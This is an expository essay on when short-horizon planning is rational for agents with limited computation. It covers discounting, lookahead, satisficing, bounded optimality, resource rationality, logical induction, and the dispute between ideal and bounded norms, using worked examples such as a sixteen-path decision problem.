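# Short-horizon planning under limited computation: when it is rational, and what follows for AI agents

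## What it means to plan with a short horizon

In short-horizon planning, an agent works out the consequences of its options for a limited number of future steps and then acts. That number of steps is the planning horizon. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists and philosophers ask whether an agent that plans this way can count as rational. Computer scientists face the same problem in practice, because their programs have to pick a move or an answer before the computing time runs out.

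### The parts of a decision problem

In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do later. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard and whose turn it is. An action takes the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward is a number that measures how good a step's immediate result is. The agent's goal is a large total reward over the whole sequence, and an action with a poor reward now may lead to much better ones later.

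A decision tree is a diagram of such a problem. It starts from a single point, or node. Each action is a branch to a further node, and the outcomes are at the ends. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) takes an example from the *Odyssey*. Sailors whose shortest route passes the Sirens' island see two branches: go near and arrive early, or avoid the island and arrive late. With that tree, they go near. The fuller tree has one more node after "go near", where a sailor either sails on or stays to listen and dies. In the story, no earlier sailor who heard the singing had the will to sail on, so sailors who see this node avoid the island. Hammond's sailors lacked the node because nobody had told them of the danger. A chess player more often lacks a node because there wasn't time to reach it, but the omission can lead to the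 same kind of mistake.

A discount factor puts rewards that arrive at different times on a common scale. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away counts for about 35; with 0.99, it counts for about 90. An agent with a discount factor of 1 gives a distant reward the same weight as an immediate one.

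The last piece is the value function, an estimate of the total future reward obtainable from a given state. On a small, complete tree the agent can compute this figure exactly. It starts at the end, finds the best outcome available at each final choice, carries that number back one node, and repeats until it reaches the beginning. On a tree that the agent has cut short, the backward pass has nothing to start from at the cut. Hammond fills the gap with a "subjective evaluation", the agent's own estimate of what the missing part would have been worth on a full analysis. With a planning horizon of h steps, the agent then picks the action that leads to the largest value of

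r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰV

where the r's are the rewards in order, γ is the discount factor and V is the estimated value of the state at which the search stops. (Where chance plays a part, the agent takes the average over the possible results.) A great deal hangs on V. If the estimate were exact, looking one step ahead would be enough for perfect play. If the agent has no estimate and puts zero there, everything past the cut drops out of the choice. One way for a chess program to obtain the estimate, which Hammond describes, is Monte Carlo tree search: the program plays many simulated games from a position, with a little randomness in the moves, and averages the scores.

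An agent that looks ten steps ahead can take one action, observe the result, and plan again without committing to the other nine. Hammond describes a cycle in which the agent discards the branches that its last decision ruled out, enriches what remains of the tree, and makes the best choice at its first node. Enriching matters most, because the resources that went into the discarded branches can now be used to look further along the others. Hammond's cautionary example is Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, who in 2006 overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Kramnik said afterwards that he had calculated the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after each move. Hammond's reading, which is conjecture, is that Kramnik had become fixed on his old picture of the game and failed to revise it. Even careful replanning can correct a mistake only while the mistake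 is reversible, so it cannot help sailors who learn about the Sirens once they are already within earshot.

The agent's inference budget is the computation it may use before it must act, and this limits how much it can plan at each turn. It may be measured in time, money, nodes evaluated or, for a language model, tokens, which are the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. The budget is often part of the problem. Hammond points out, for example, that a full description of a position in tournament chess has to include the minutes left on each player's clock.

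### Why the horizon has to be short

An agent with two possible actions at every step has 2 nodes to examine one step ahead, 4 at the next step, and 8 at the one after that. If each node takes one evaluation, looking three steps ahead takes 14 evaluations, and looking ten steps ahead takes 2,046. With b actions per step and a horizon of h, the count is b + b² + … + bʰ, and the deepest layer always accounts for more than half of it. At a million evaluations per second, a search forty steps deep with only two actions per step takes about 25 days, and a forty-first step adds another 25. If chance gives each of the two actions two possible outcomes, three steps take 84 evaluations and ten take about 1.4 million.

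By the same arithmetic, doubling the computation extends the horizon by only about one step when there are two actions per step. In chess it extends the horizon by even less. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon estimated in 1955 that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. That is roughly 32 options per move, so doubling the computation adds about a fifth of one move. Exhaustive analysis has therefore reached only the simplest positions. The published tables of perfect play that Hammond cites cover boards with at most seven pieces, while a game begins with thirty-two.

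Checking beliefs for consistency runs into the same kind of growth as planning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person with just 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking them all means going through about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

Planning further ahead can take little extra computation when a problem has few states, even if many paths run through them. Suppose a robot can step left or right in a corridor of twenty cells. A search tree a hundred steps deep has more than 10³⁰ nodes, but the robot can only be in one of twenty cells at each step. If it works backward from the last step and evaluates both moves in each cell, it needs at most 20 × 2 × 100 = 4,000 evaluations. Exponential growth remains a problem where new states keep appearing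 as the agent looks further ahead.

The other qualification is that an agent can limit breadth instead of depth. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He looked for a line that led to a clearly won position, then examined the opponent's possible replies to it, and needed fewer than 100 of the 10²⁴ variations. Limited computation therefore requires an agent to leave most of the tree unexamined, but not necessarily to use a short horizon, which is just the simplest way to decide which part to leave out.

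### Simon and bounded rationality

Simon's 1955 article is the usual starting point for this question. Economists of his day assumed that a chooser knows the available options, can attach a definite value to every outcome, and can calculate which option is best. Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations in any complex situation, and he proposed replacing this "global rationality" with a kind that fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. He soon named it bounded rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. His best-known suggestion for how a bounded agent might choose is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset level of acceptability and then taking it.

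Simon's 1976 paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* draws a distinction that recurs in the later debate. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals within the limits that the situation imposes. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The prices and contents of the foods determine one right answer, regardless of who looks for it or how. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so it is judged by how the agent reached its choice. Here Simon's example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route through a set of cities. A finite list of all routes contains the shortest one, but for any sizeable set of cities no computer can get through the list. A useful theory of rationality for the salesman therefore has to be a theory of efficient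 methods for finding good routes. Simon thought chess experts were procedurally rational. They seldom look at as many as 100 branches before moving, and they rely on a large store of familiar patterns to choose which branches to look at.

The boundary between the two notions is less firm than it appears from their definitions. In the 1955 article, Simon had already observed that some of the limits on a choice are within the chooser. An animal's top running speed restricts what it can do, and so does the speed at which it can think. If slow thinking counts as a limit imposed by the situation, a choice that falls short of the theoretical best may still be substantively rational for that agent. Otherwise, the choice is not substantively rational, even though the agent could not have made a better one.

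### Four things called myopia

People call an agent short-sighted, or myopic, for at least four different reasons, and confusing these reasons leads to bad arguments about short horizons.

An agent may care less about the future than about the present. Someone who takes £100 today over a certain £150 next year knows about the later sum but gives it less weight. A short-term objective is the extreme case, giving no weight to outcomes after a certain point, even if the agent can foresee them. For example, a tenant whose lease ends in June may know that the gutter will fail in July and still not repair it.

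Short lookahead, by contrast, is a limit on how far an agent searches, whatever it cares about. In one of Hammond's examples, a public agency considers deepening a village well, adds up the costs of drilling and the effects on local prices, and finds the project worthwhile. It has not considered whether the deeper well will lower the water table under the neighbouring villages. The agency may care a great deal about the neighbours, but its analysis stopped before it reached the effects on them.

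The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou uses "myopic planning" to mean forming an intention without judging whether one will be able, or have reason, to carry it out. In *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning* (2004), she gives the example of intending to finish a paper tomorrow without having thought about tomorrow at all, when a little reflection would tell her that urgent chores will take up the day. If she instead falsely believed that she would have time for both, she would be mistaken rather than myopic. Andreou distinguishes myopic planning from giving less weight to one's future good, and argues that a rational agent can sometimes plan myopically.

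In the remaining sense, an agent has a short horizon because its training rewarded only immediate results. Suppose a call-centre manager scores a clerk's calls by how fast they end. After a year, the clerk habitually cuts callers short, even though the clerk may wish the company well and may be able to foresee that it will lose customers. Developers can train a machine in the same way.

Caring less about the future and searching only a few steps ahead are the easiest pair to confuse, since they often lead to the same choice. Suppose Ada gives full weight to every reward but looks only one step ahead, with no estimate of what lies beyond. Ben looks three steps ahead and has a discount factor of 0.5. Both choose between Left, which gives a reward of 4 at once and nothing afterwards, and Right, which gives 1 at once, nothing at the second step and 10 at the third. Ada compares 4 with 1 and chooses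 Left. Ben compares 4 with 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5 and also chooses Left. If the last reward is 20 instead of 10, Right is worth 6 to Ben, so he switches. Ada is more patient than Ben, but she still chooses Left because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see the 20.

Ada and Ben also need different remedies. If Ada searches two steps further, she goes right even when the last payment is only 10, because she now compares 4 with 11. Searching further wouldn't change Ben's choice, because he has already seen everything, so he would choose differently only if he wanted something different.

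An agent that discounts heavily loses little by searching only a few steps ahead, but a short search does not imply heavy discounting. In a problem with no end, a discount factor of 0.5 puts less than a thousandth of the total weight on rewards more than ten steps away. A factor of 0.99 puts about 90 per cent of the weight on those rewards, so a ten-step search misses most of what the agent values.

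It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it has short-term goals or just poor foresight. People commonly prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, yet take £100 today over £110 tomorrow. Economists often explain such reversals by hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that perfectly patient agents can produce the same reversals if their forecasts of distant rewards are noisy. An agent that knows its forecast is unreliable gives it less weight, and the forecast becomes more accurate as the date approaches. Such agents can be recognised because they do not want to bind themselves in advance, since their problem is poor information rather than weak will, and because the better forecasters among them look more patient. This result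 comes from a model, so it does not establish how much human impatience is due to poor foresight, but it does mean that short-sighted choices alone cannot show that an agent has short-term goals.

### Three questions

An agent with limited computation cannot examine everything, but that alone does not make a short horizon rational. Within a fixed budget, the agent can still look deeper along fewer lines, put more work into estimating what lies beyond the horizon, or stop early and save computation for a later decision. Depending on the problem, a three-step horizon may be the best use of the budget or a serious mistake.

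Whether planning with a short horizon is rational depends on the standard used to judge it. Ideal rationality requires the best choice given the evidence and treats reasoning as free and unlimited. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to satisfy the theory in full, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Other standards take the agent's limits into account. One of them, bounded optimality, requires only that an agent's program do as well as any program its machine can run.

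An agent that cannot look far ahead may do better with an objective it can check one step ahead. For example, if the agent will not see the Sirens in time, an instruction to keep a league away from their island may work better than an instruction to get home alive, because the agent can check its distance from the island at each step. But how well the instruction works depends on how well the designer foresaw the dangers, and it can also rule out plans that would have succeeded. This one would have ruled out Odysseus's voyage past the island with his crew's ears full of wax.

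## Standards of rationality for agents with limited computation

Two people who disagree about whether an agent chose rationally may be evaluating different things. One may be judging the act, and the other the computations that led to it or the program that ran them.

A small example, the sixteen-path case, shows how the standards differ. An agent can go Left or Right. Left gives a reward of 10 immediately and leaves no further choices. Right gives no immediate reward but leads to sixteen paths, one of which ends in a reward of 20 and the rest in nothing. The agent could find the 20 by calculation alone, because its location follows from facts the agent already has, just as a forced checkmate follows from the position on the board. Across the many cases of this kind that the agent might face, the 20 is equally likely to be on any of the paths. The agent can work out where a path ends by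 examining it, but it has time to examine at most four paths before it must act.

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, stresses that judging whether an agent with limited computation is rational requires an account of both what is good for it and what it can do. Here, what is good for the agent is its payoff. The standards differ in how fully they take into account what the agent can do.

### Ideal and calculative rationality

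Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, put the main standards into a common notation. They describe an agent by its agent function f, which gives the action the agent takes after each possible history of observations. An environment E consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent observes. A utility function U gives a number to each complete history of states. V(f, E) is then the utility of the history that results when f acts in E. If the agent may face any of several environments, V is the average over them, weighted by their probabilities. Ideal rationality, which Russell and Subramanian call perfect rationality, requires the function

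f_opt = argmax over f of V(f, E)

where "argmax" means whichever f makes V largest. The search covers all possible functions, including those that no machine could compute in time. The standard therefore evaluates acts by their expected utility, however hard the best one is to find.

An ideal agent has unlimited computation but doesn't have to know everything about the world. If a lottery had placed the 20 behind one of sixteen sealed doors, thinking would not help find it. A door picked at random would be worth only 20/16 = 1.25 on average, so the ideal agent would go Left too. In the sixteen-path case, the ideal agent can calculate where the 20 is, so it goes Right and collects it.

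A program has calculative rationality if it eventually returns the choice that was rational when it started deliberating, however late the answer arrives. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Every move it produces is the best one, but its agent function is not f_opt, because it loses on time and an ideal player would take account of the clock. A program that examines every path in the sixteen-path case before answering is also calculatively rational, but it will usually have no answer when the agent has to act.

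### Satisficing, type II and metalevel rationality

Simon's satisficing agent stops at the first option that reaches its preset level, without calculating what further search would be worth. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of a person who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so the person takes it and doesn't look at the remaining five.

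A satisficing agent compares each option it examines with the level and ignores the options it hasn't examined. Its choice therefore depends almost entirely on how it sets the level. At a level of 10, the agent in the sixteen-path case goes Left immediately. At a level of 15, it searches for the 20, and if four examinations don't find it, the agent has no acceptable option left and needs a rule for lowering the level. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers had calculated optimal levels for certain problems, but object that those researchers held the rest of the agent's design fixed. Lieder and Griffiths cite a result more favourable to satisficing by Caplin and colleagues (2011), who showed that satisficing with an adjustable level is the best strategy a limited agent can use in some problems where information takes resources to obtain.

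The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a limited agent should calculate the value of searching. He called ideal rationality "type I" and defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The definition applies to deliberation and act together, but it doesn't specify whether the agent maximises over possible deliberations about the decision at hand or over general ways of deliberating.

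Russell and Subramanian adopt the first reading and call it metalevel rationality. For each decision, the agent must carry out the best available combination of a sequence of computations and an action, and the computations must select the action. In chess with a time limit per move, the agent must examine whichever set of positions, of all those it could examine in time, leads it to the best move. Taken literally, this standard requires the agent in the sixteen-path case to examine the path with the 20 first and then take it.

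But the agent can't know which path to examine first without knowing where the 20 is. Russell and Subramanian point out more generally that choosing the best computations takes computation, and is often harder than solving the original problem. Rough approximations, such as a rule that limits lookahead in a chess program, work in practice. But on a strict reading, such a rule fails the standard of metalevel rationality in every decision where some other computation would have done better, and we can't use the standard to say that the rule was still a good one to have.

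### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's remedy is to evaluate the program. An agent program l runs on a machine M, which can run only the programs in a set L_M. When l runs on M, the result is an agent function, Agent(l, M), that includes all the delays: if the program is still thinking, the function's output at that moment may be to do nothing. With the utility function written out, the bounded-optimal program is

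l_opt = argmax over l ∈ L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

Here E is the set of environments in which the program has to work, with a probability for each. Bounded optimality differs from the ideal standard only in taking the maximum over the functions that the agent's machine can actually produce, instead of over all functions. If the machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them meets this standard. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of those that play legal chess must have the best expected results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

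Russell and Subramanian identify the best program for a simpler kind of machine, an agent with a stock of ready-made decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. If the agent faces a known deadline, the best program is the procedure with the highest expected quality that finishes in time. If the deadline is random, a sequence of procedures may do better than a single one, because a quick procedure provides an answer to fall back on if the deadline arrives before a slower one finishes. They simulated a mail sorter in which neural networks of different speeds read postcodes and the next letter could arrive at any moment. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same machine.

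Strict bounded optimality is fragile. A program can lose its status as soon as someone replaces one instruction with a slightly faster equivalent, which makes general theorems hard to prove. Computer scientists who study the speed of algorithms avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors and comparing how running times grow. Russell and Subramanian do the same with asymptotic bounded optimality. In its worst-case form, a program l has this property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every problem size n above n₀,

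V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster (or given k times the memory), and V* is the lowest value the program obtains across environments of size n. A program qualifies if a fixed increase in speed lets it match every other program on all large enough problems. An average-case version compares expected values instead.

One benefit of the looser standard is that a single program can be good enough for every deadline. It runs the best programs for deadlines of one, two, four, eight seconds and so on, in that order, and gives its best answer so far when the actual deadline arrives. If the deadline is t seconds, the first program in the series designed for at least t seconds was designed for less than 2t, and running it and all its predecessors takes less than 4t. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes that program before the deadline. The weakness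 of the looser standard is that it allows any fixed speedup k, and Russell and Subramanian concede that an enormous k would make it uninteresting.

### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. They define the best mind for a given brain as the one with the highest expected utility over a whole life, out of all the minds that the brain could support. Nobody can calculate that, so they divide life into episodes and look for the best way to make one decision:

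h*(s₀, B, E) = argmax over h ∈ H_B of 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)]

The heuristic h is a procedure for reaching a judgment or decision, and H_B is the set of heuristics that brain B can carry out. The starting state s₀ consists of what the person has observed and believes, and E is the environment. The first term is the expected utility of the result. In the second, t_h is the time the heuristic takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it uses, and λ is the utility a unit of those resources would have produced elsewhere per unit of time. The second term accounts for the fact that mental resources used on this decision are not available for later ones. Other versions penalize different things. For example, *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) describes models that penalize the agent for departing from a default way of acting.

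A hard limit on computation and a penalty for using it can favour different decision procedures, because the limit only rules some procedures out, while the penalty lowers the score of every procedure. One of Russell and Subramanian's examples has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. With a six-second deadline, the five-second procedure is best. If each second instead subtracts a fixed amount from quality, the seven-second procedure is best when that amount is below 0.1. When it is above 0.1, all three have negative scores and the two-second procedure's is the least negative. All three tie at exactly 0.1, so no fixed penalty makes the five-second procedure the sole best choice.

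The difference is partly substantive and partly a matter of where the penalty for time is counted, because the designer of a bounded-optimal agent can include that penalty in U. Lieder and Griffiths's formula uses both a penalty and a hard limit, H_B.

Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people to solve the formula. In their account, evolution and learning have done most of that work, and the person just runs the resulting heuristic. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) challenges this account with a proof that the adaptation problem it assigns to evolution is itself intractable. Lieder and Griffiths already allow that adaptation is limited and that people's heuristics will fall short of the best. They also present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, and explicitly deny that it is a new norm for assessing human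 judgments. Icard does treat it as a means of assessment. Which standard should be used to judge a limited agent is a separate dispute.

### The verdicts on the sixteen-path case

An agent that looks one step ahead, with no estimate of what lies beyond, compares 10 with 0, goes Left and earns 10. The best program for a machine with four free examinations checks four paths, takes the 20 if it finds it and otherwise goes Left. It succeeds in four cases out of sixteen, so its expected payoff is

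(1/4 × 20) + (3/4 × 10) = 12.5

Suppose each examination now reduces the payoff by a fixed amount. The program stops when it finds the 20, which happens on the first, second or third examination with a probability of 1/16 each. Otherwise it makes all four, so on average it makes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 13)/16 = 3.625 examinations. Searching raises the expected payoff by 2.5 before these reductions, so it is worthwhile only if each reduction is below 2.5/3.625, or about 0.69. If the reduction is larger, stopping after fewer failures would not help, because each failure leaves fewer places where the 20 could be and so makes the next examination more valuable.

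| Standard | What it evaluates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rationality | The act | Go Right and take the path with the 20 |
| Calculative rationality | The answer a program eventually returns | Search until the 20 turns up, however long it takes |
| Satisficing | The chosen option, against a preset level | Go Left if the level is 10 or less; otherwise search |
| Type II rationality, in expected terms | The deliberation and the act together | Examine up to four paths if the price is below 0.69; otherwise go Left |
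| Metalevel rationality, read literally | The computations and the act in this one decision | Examine the path with the 20 first, then take it |
| Bounded optimality, with free examinations | The program | Examine up to four paths, then go Left if none has the 20 |
| Resource rationality | The procedure, less its cost | Examine up to four paths if the price is below 0.69; otherwise go Left |

One-step lookahead falls 10 short of the ideal and 2.5 short of the bounded optimum. It is the resource-rational policy once the deduction for each examination exceeds 0.69. A short horizon can therefore be a mistake or the best available policy in the same problem, depending on the size of that deduction.

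The choice between average and worst cases matters just as much. Any deterministic program that examines only four paths earns at most 10 if the 20 is on one of the others. One-step lookahead earns 10 wherever the 20 is, so no program has a better worst case on this machine. But one-step lookahead never uses extra speed, so it also earns 10 on a machine a thousand times faster. It therefore fails the average-case version of asymptotic bounded optimality for every k.

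### How the machine and the environments change the verdict

If the machine has no time to examine any path, going Left is the best it can do, and one-step lookahead is bounded-optimal. Each examination adds 10/16 to the expected payoff, so with time for eight the machine has an expected payoff of 15. With time for fifteen it always earns 20, because if the 20 is not on any of the fifteen paths it examines, it must be on the last one. The bounded optimum is then the same as the ideal.

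Raising the limit on examinations can also make searching worthwhile. If each examination subtracts 1 from the payoff, a machine limited to four should not search at all. Without the limit, the machine can search until it finds the 20, which takes about 8.4 examinations on average and leaves a net payoff of about 11.6, more than it would get by going Left.

Different budgets can also favour different programs. Suppose one program spends its first two examinations building an index and can then check two paths per examination. With a budget of three examinations, it checks two paths, while a plain search checks three. With a budget of eight, it checks twelve and the plain search checks eight. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes comparing systems across all budgets at once, with the amount of outside information held fixed. One system counts as better than another only if it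 can match every level of performance the other reaches without doing more work than the other. Sunehag adds that the comparison depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, if an earlier calculation left a note of where the 20 is, an agent already knows the answer if the note counts as part of it, but has received a hint if the note counts as outside help.

The set of environments and their probabilities can change which program is bounded-optimal, even on the same machine. Suppose the 20 is on the first path three times out of four, and otherwise equally likely to be on any of the rest. A machine that cannot examine anything should now go Right and take the first path, for an expected 15. A machine with four examinations should check the first path and three others, for an expected 18. If the set contains just one environment, with the 20 on the seventh path, the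 best program is the single instruction "Right, seventh path". It examines nothing and earns 20 on any machine that can store it. Calling a program bounded-optimal therefore means little without specifying which environments it must work in and how likely each one is. If a designer makes the set too narrow, a program that has only memorised an answer can meet the standard.

Computational limits can change which strategies are rational when agents interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Russell and Subramanian note that when players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Neyman showed in 1985 that an almost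 fully cooperative equilibrium also exists if the players are simple machines with fewer internal states than an exponential function of the number of rounds.

### Reasoning without logical omniscience

The calculations for the sixteen-path case give each path a probability of 1/16. The agent's designer can defend that figure as a frequency over many cases. But the agent cannot assign it in a single case without breaking the ordinary laws of probability, because the location follows logically from what the agent already knows, and those laws require it to be certain of anything that follows from facts it is certain of. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit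 as of the sum. This requirement to be certain of every logical truth is called logical omniscience.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a weaker requirement. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A probability of 10 per cent means the reasoner will buy or sell the share at 10 cents. A slow theorem prover gradually proves or disproves statements. The exact condition, given in the shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can build up holdings whose possible value grows without limit while the trader's possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner that satisfies this condition is called a logical inductor, and they prove that a computable one exists.

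The market leads the reasoner to learn patterns in statements long before it can prove or disprove them. If there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and profit without limit. By the same reasoning, a logical inductor that met an endless series of sixteen-path problems would come to give each path a probability of about 1/16 of leading to the 20, provided no efficient method could locate the 20 more reliably.

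Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm is impractical. It wastes computation, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it does not select which questions to spend computation on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. In each of a sequence of decisions, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. To count as rational, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. In addition, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have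 tested it by choosing the options it recommends, and the rewards on those tests must have fallen short of the predictions by an ever-growing total.

The two conditions together determine what a rational agent does in a repeated bet on π, without requiring it to compute the digits. In each round the agent can take a sure amount x, which varies between 0 and 1, or the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises x. This promise is always met, so the agent can estimate less than x only finitely many times. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly under 1/2. The digits average 1/2 on any test the agent can devise, so this promise is met too, and the agent's estimate cannot stay below 1/2 either. The agent must also earn what it estimates, so in all but a vanishing share of rounds it has to take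 the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure amount when x is above 1/2.

A hypothesis can also carry out a search. In a repeated sixteen-path problem, one hypothesis might examine four paths, recommend the 20 if it finds it and Left otherwise, and promise exactly what it has found. Because its promises are always accurate, an agent that takes it seriously must eventually average at least 12.5, the bounded optimum for four examinations. The standard does not assess the agent's first attempt.

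Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality leaves a designer to find the best program, which is usually very hard. A bounded inductive agent finds good policies by experience, which Oesterheld and colleagues see as the main difference between the two approaches. They give a general recipe for building such an agent, in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision and lose wealth when they overestimate the reward. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and its good behaviour is guaranteed only in the long run. Its objective is to maximise the reward from the present decision, regardless of the effect on later ones. The criterion therefore suits a series of separate bets better than a plan in which an early sacrifice makes a later gain possible.

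## Should ideal or bounded norms judge a limited agent?

In the sixteen-path case, suppose an agent examines the four paths it has time for, finds nothing and goes Left for 10, when one of the other paths led to 20. By the standard of ideal rationality it chose wrongly. By the standard of bounded optimality its program did as well as any program could on that machine. Many philosophers hold that only a verdict that allows for the agent's limits can tell us whether the agent was rational. The usual argument for this view has two premises:

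1. If an agent ought to do something, it can do it.
2. A limited agent cannot reason ideally, or could do so only at a cost greater than the benefit.

The conclusion is that a limited agent has no obligation to reason ideally.

### Testing the premises

The ethical principle that "ought" implies "can" means that nobody has a duty to lift a boulder that is too heavy for them. How much the principle excuses depends on what "can" means. David Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish and an ape could not, because he had the right larynx and nervous system, but he told readers not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he had never learned the language. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes applies the point to a very hard theorem that nobody has proved. He could prove it with years of study and drugs that do not yet exist, so in one sense he can. He proposes that only possibilities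 close to the actual situation matter, and in all of those he has school mathematics and would be guessing. On that reading he cannot prove the theorem, so he has no obligation to believe it.

Closeness alone does not settle every case. A taxi driver on a busy roundabout could work out 9 × 12 if he pulled over, but he is surely entitled to leave the question open and watch the road. But someone with overwhelming evidence that a friend is a murderer is not entitled to leave that question open just because he would rather not believe it. Hughes admits he does not know why concentrating on the road is an acceptable restriction and wishful thinking is not. The principle may well be true, but we cannot apply it until we decide which facts about the agent to hold fixed.

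Inability also excuses less than the argument suggests. Hughes imagines a person whose brain forces him to give too much weight to evidence that fits what he already believes. Hughes still counts the resulting beliefs as irrational, because the method that produces them is unreliable. On this view, inability can remove a duty to form a belief, but it cannot make a badly formed belief rational. Planning seems similar. An agent that cannot search past the third step has no duty to know what happens at the fourth, but it still isn't entitled to act as if nothing happens there.

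The premise about ideal reasoning combines two claims, that a limited agent cannot reason ideally and that doing so would take too much computation. Only the first concerns ability. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2024) that a person can walk from Oxford to London, but it may be irrational to do so when there is a train. Similarly, if ideal reasoning only takes too much computation, the agent can still do it, so "ought implies can" does not rule out requiring it. The argument then needs a further principle, that an agent need not do something when the resources required outweigh the benefit. This is plausible for computations, but a defender of the ideal standard can accept it, because that standard identifies the best act without settling how much effort an agent should put into finding it.

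Another problem is that the premises, even if true, show only that the agent had no duty to do the calculation. The agent in the sixteen-path case is able to go Right and take the path with the 20, even though it can't work out which path that is, so taking that path may still have been the best thing to do. A supporter of bounded norms could reply that "can" should mean "can by a reliable method", which would exclude a lucky guess. Hughes builds a condition of this kind into his theory of rational belief. The condition is reasonable, but it goes beyond the ordinary principle, and a defender of ideal norms doesn't need to accept it.

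### Carr's defence of ideal norms

Jennifer Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, accepts that people cannot meet ideal norms but argues that the norms still apply to them. Her subject is belief, though she thinks some of her points extend to choice. She starts from the linguist Angelika Kratzer's standard theory of the word "ought". On this theory, we rank possibilities from better to worse and treat some circumstances as fixed. An agent ought to do something if it does that thing in all the best possibilities that the fixed circumstances allow.

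Carr gives the example of Kerry, whose library books are due at 6 p.m. Kerry ought to return them by 6. But given that it is 5.40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both rank possibilities by the library's rules. They differ only in what they hold fixed. Similarly, Carr says people ought never to forget any of their evidence, but if they do forget some, their beliefs ought to fit the evidence they remember. Ideal and bounded norms rank possibilities in the same way, but bounded norms hold some of our mental limitations fixed, while ideal norms hold none fixed. In the sixteen-path case, the agent ought to take the path with the 20, but given that it can examine only four paths, it ought to examine four and go Left if it finds nothing.

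If Carr is right, the ideal standard can evaluate a choice without telling the agent how to choose or blaming it for choosing badly. "Ought implies can" is most convincing as a limit on guidance and blame, because telling an agent to take a path it cannot identify is useless, and blaming it for missing that path is unfair. Carr does not draw exactly this distinction, but she does describe ordinary thinkers as falling short of the ideal while their limitations excuse them. The evaluation is useful even when nobody is at fault. For example, someone deciding whether to buy the agent a faster machine needs to know that the best four-examination program averages 12.5, while an ideal reasoner would always get 20.

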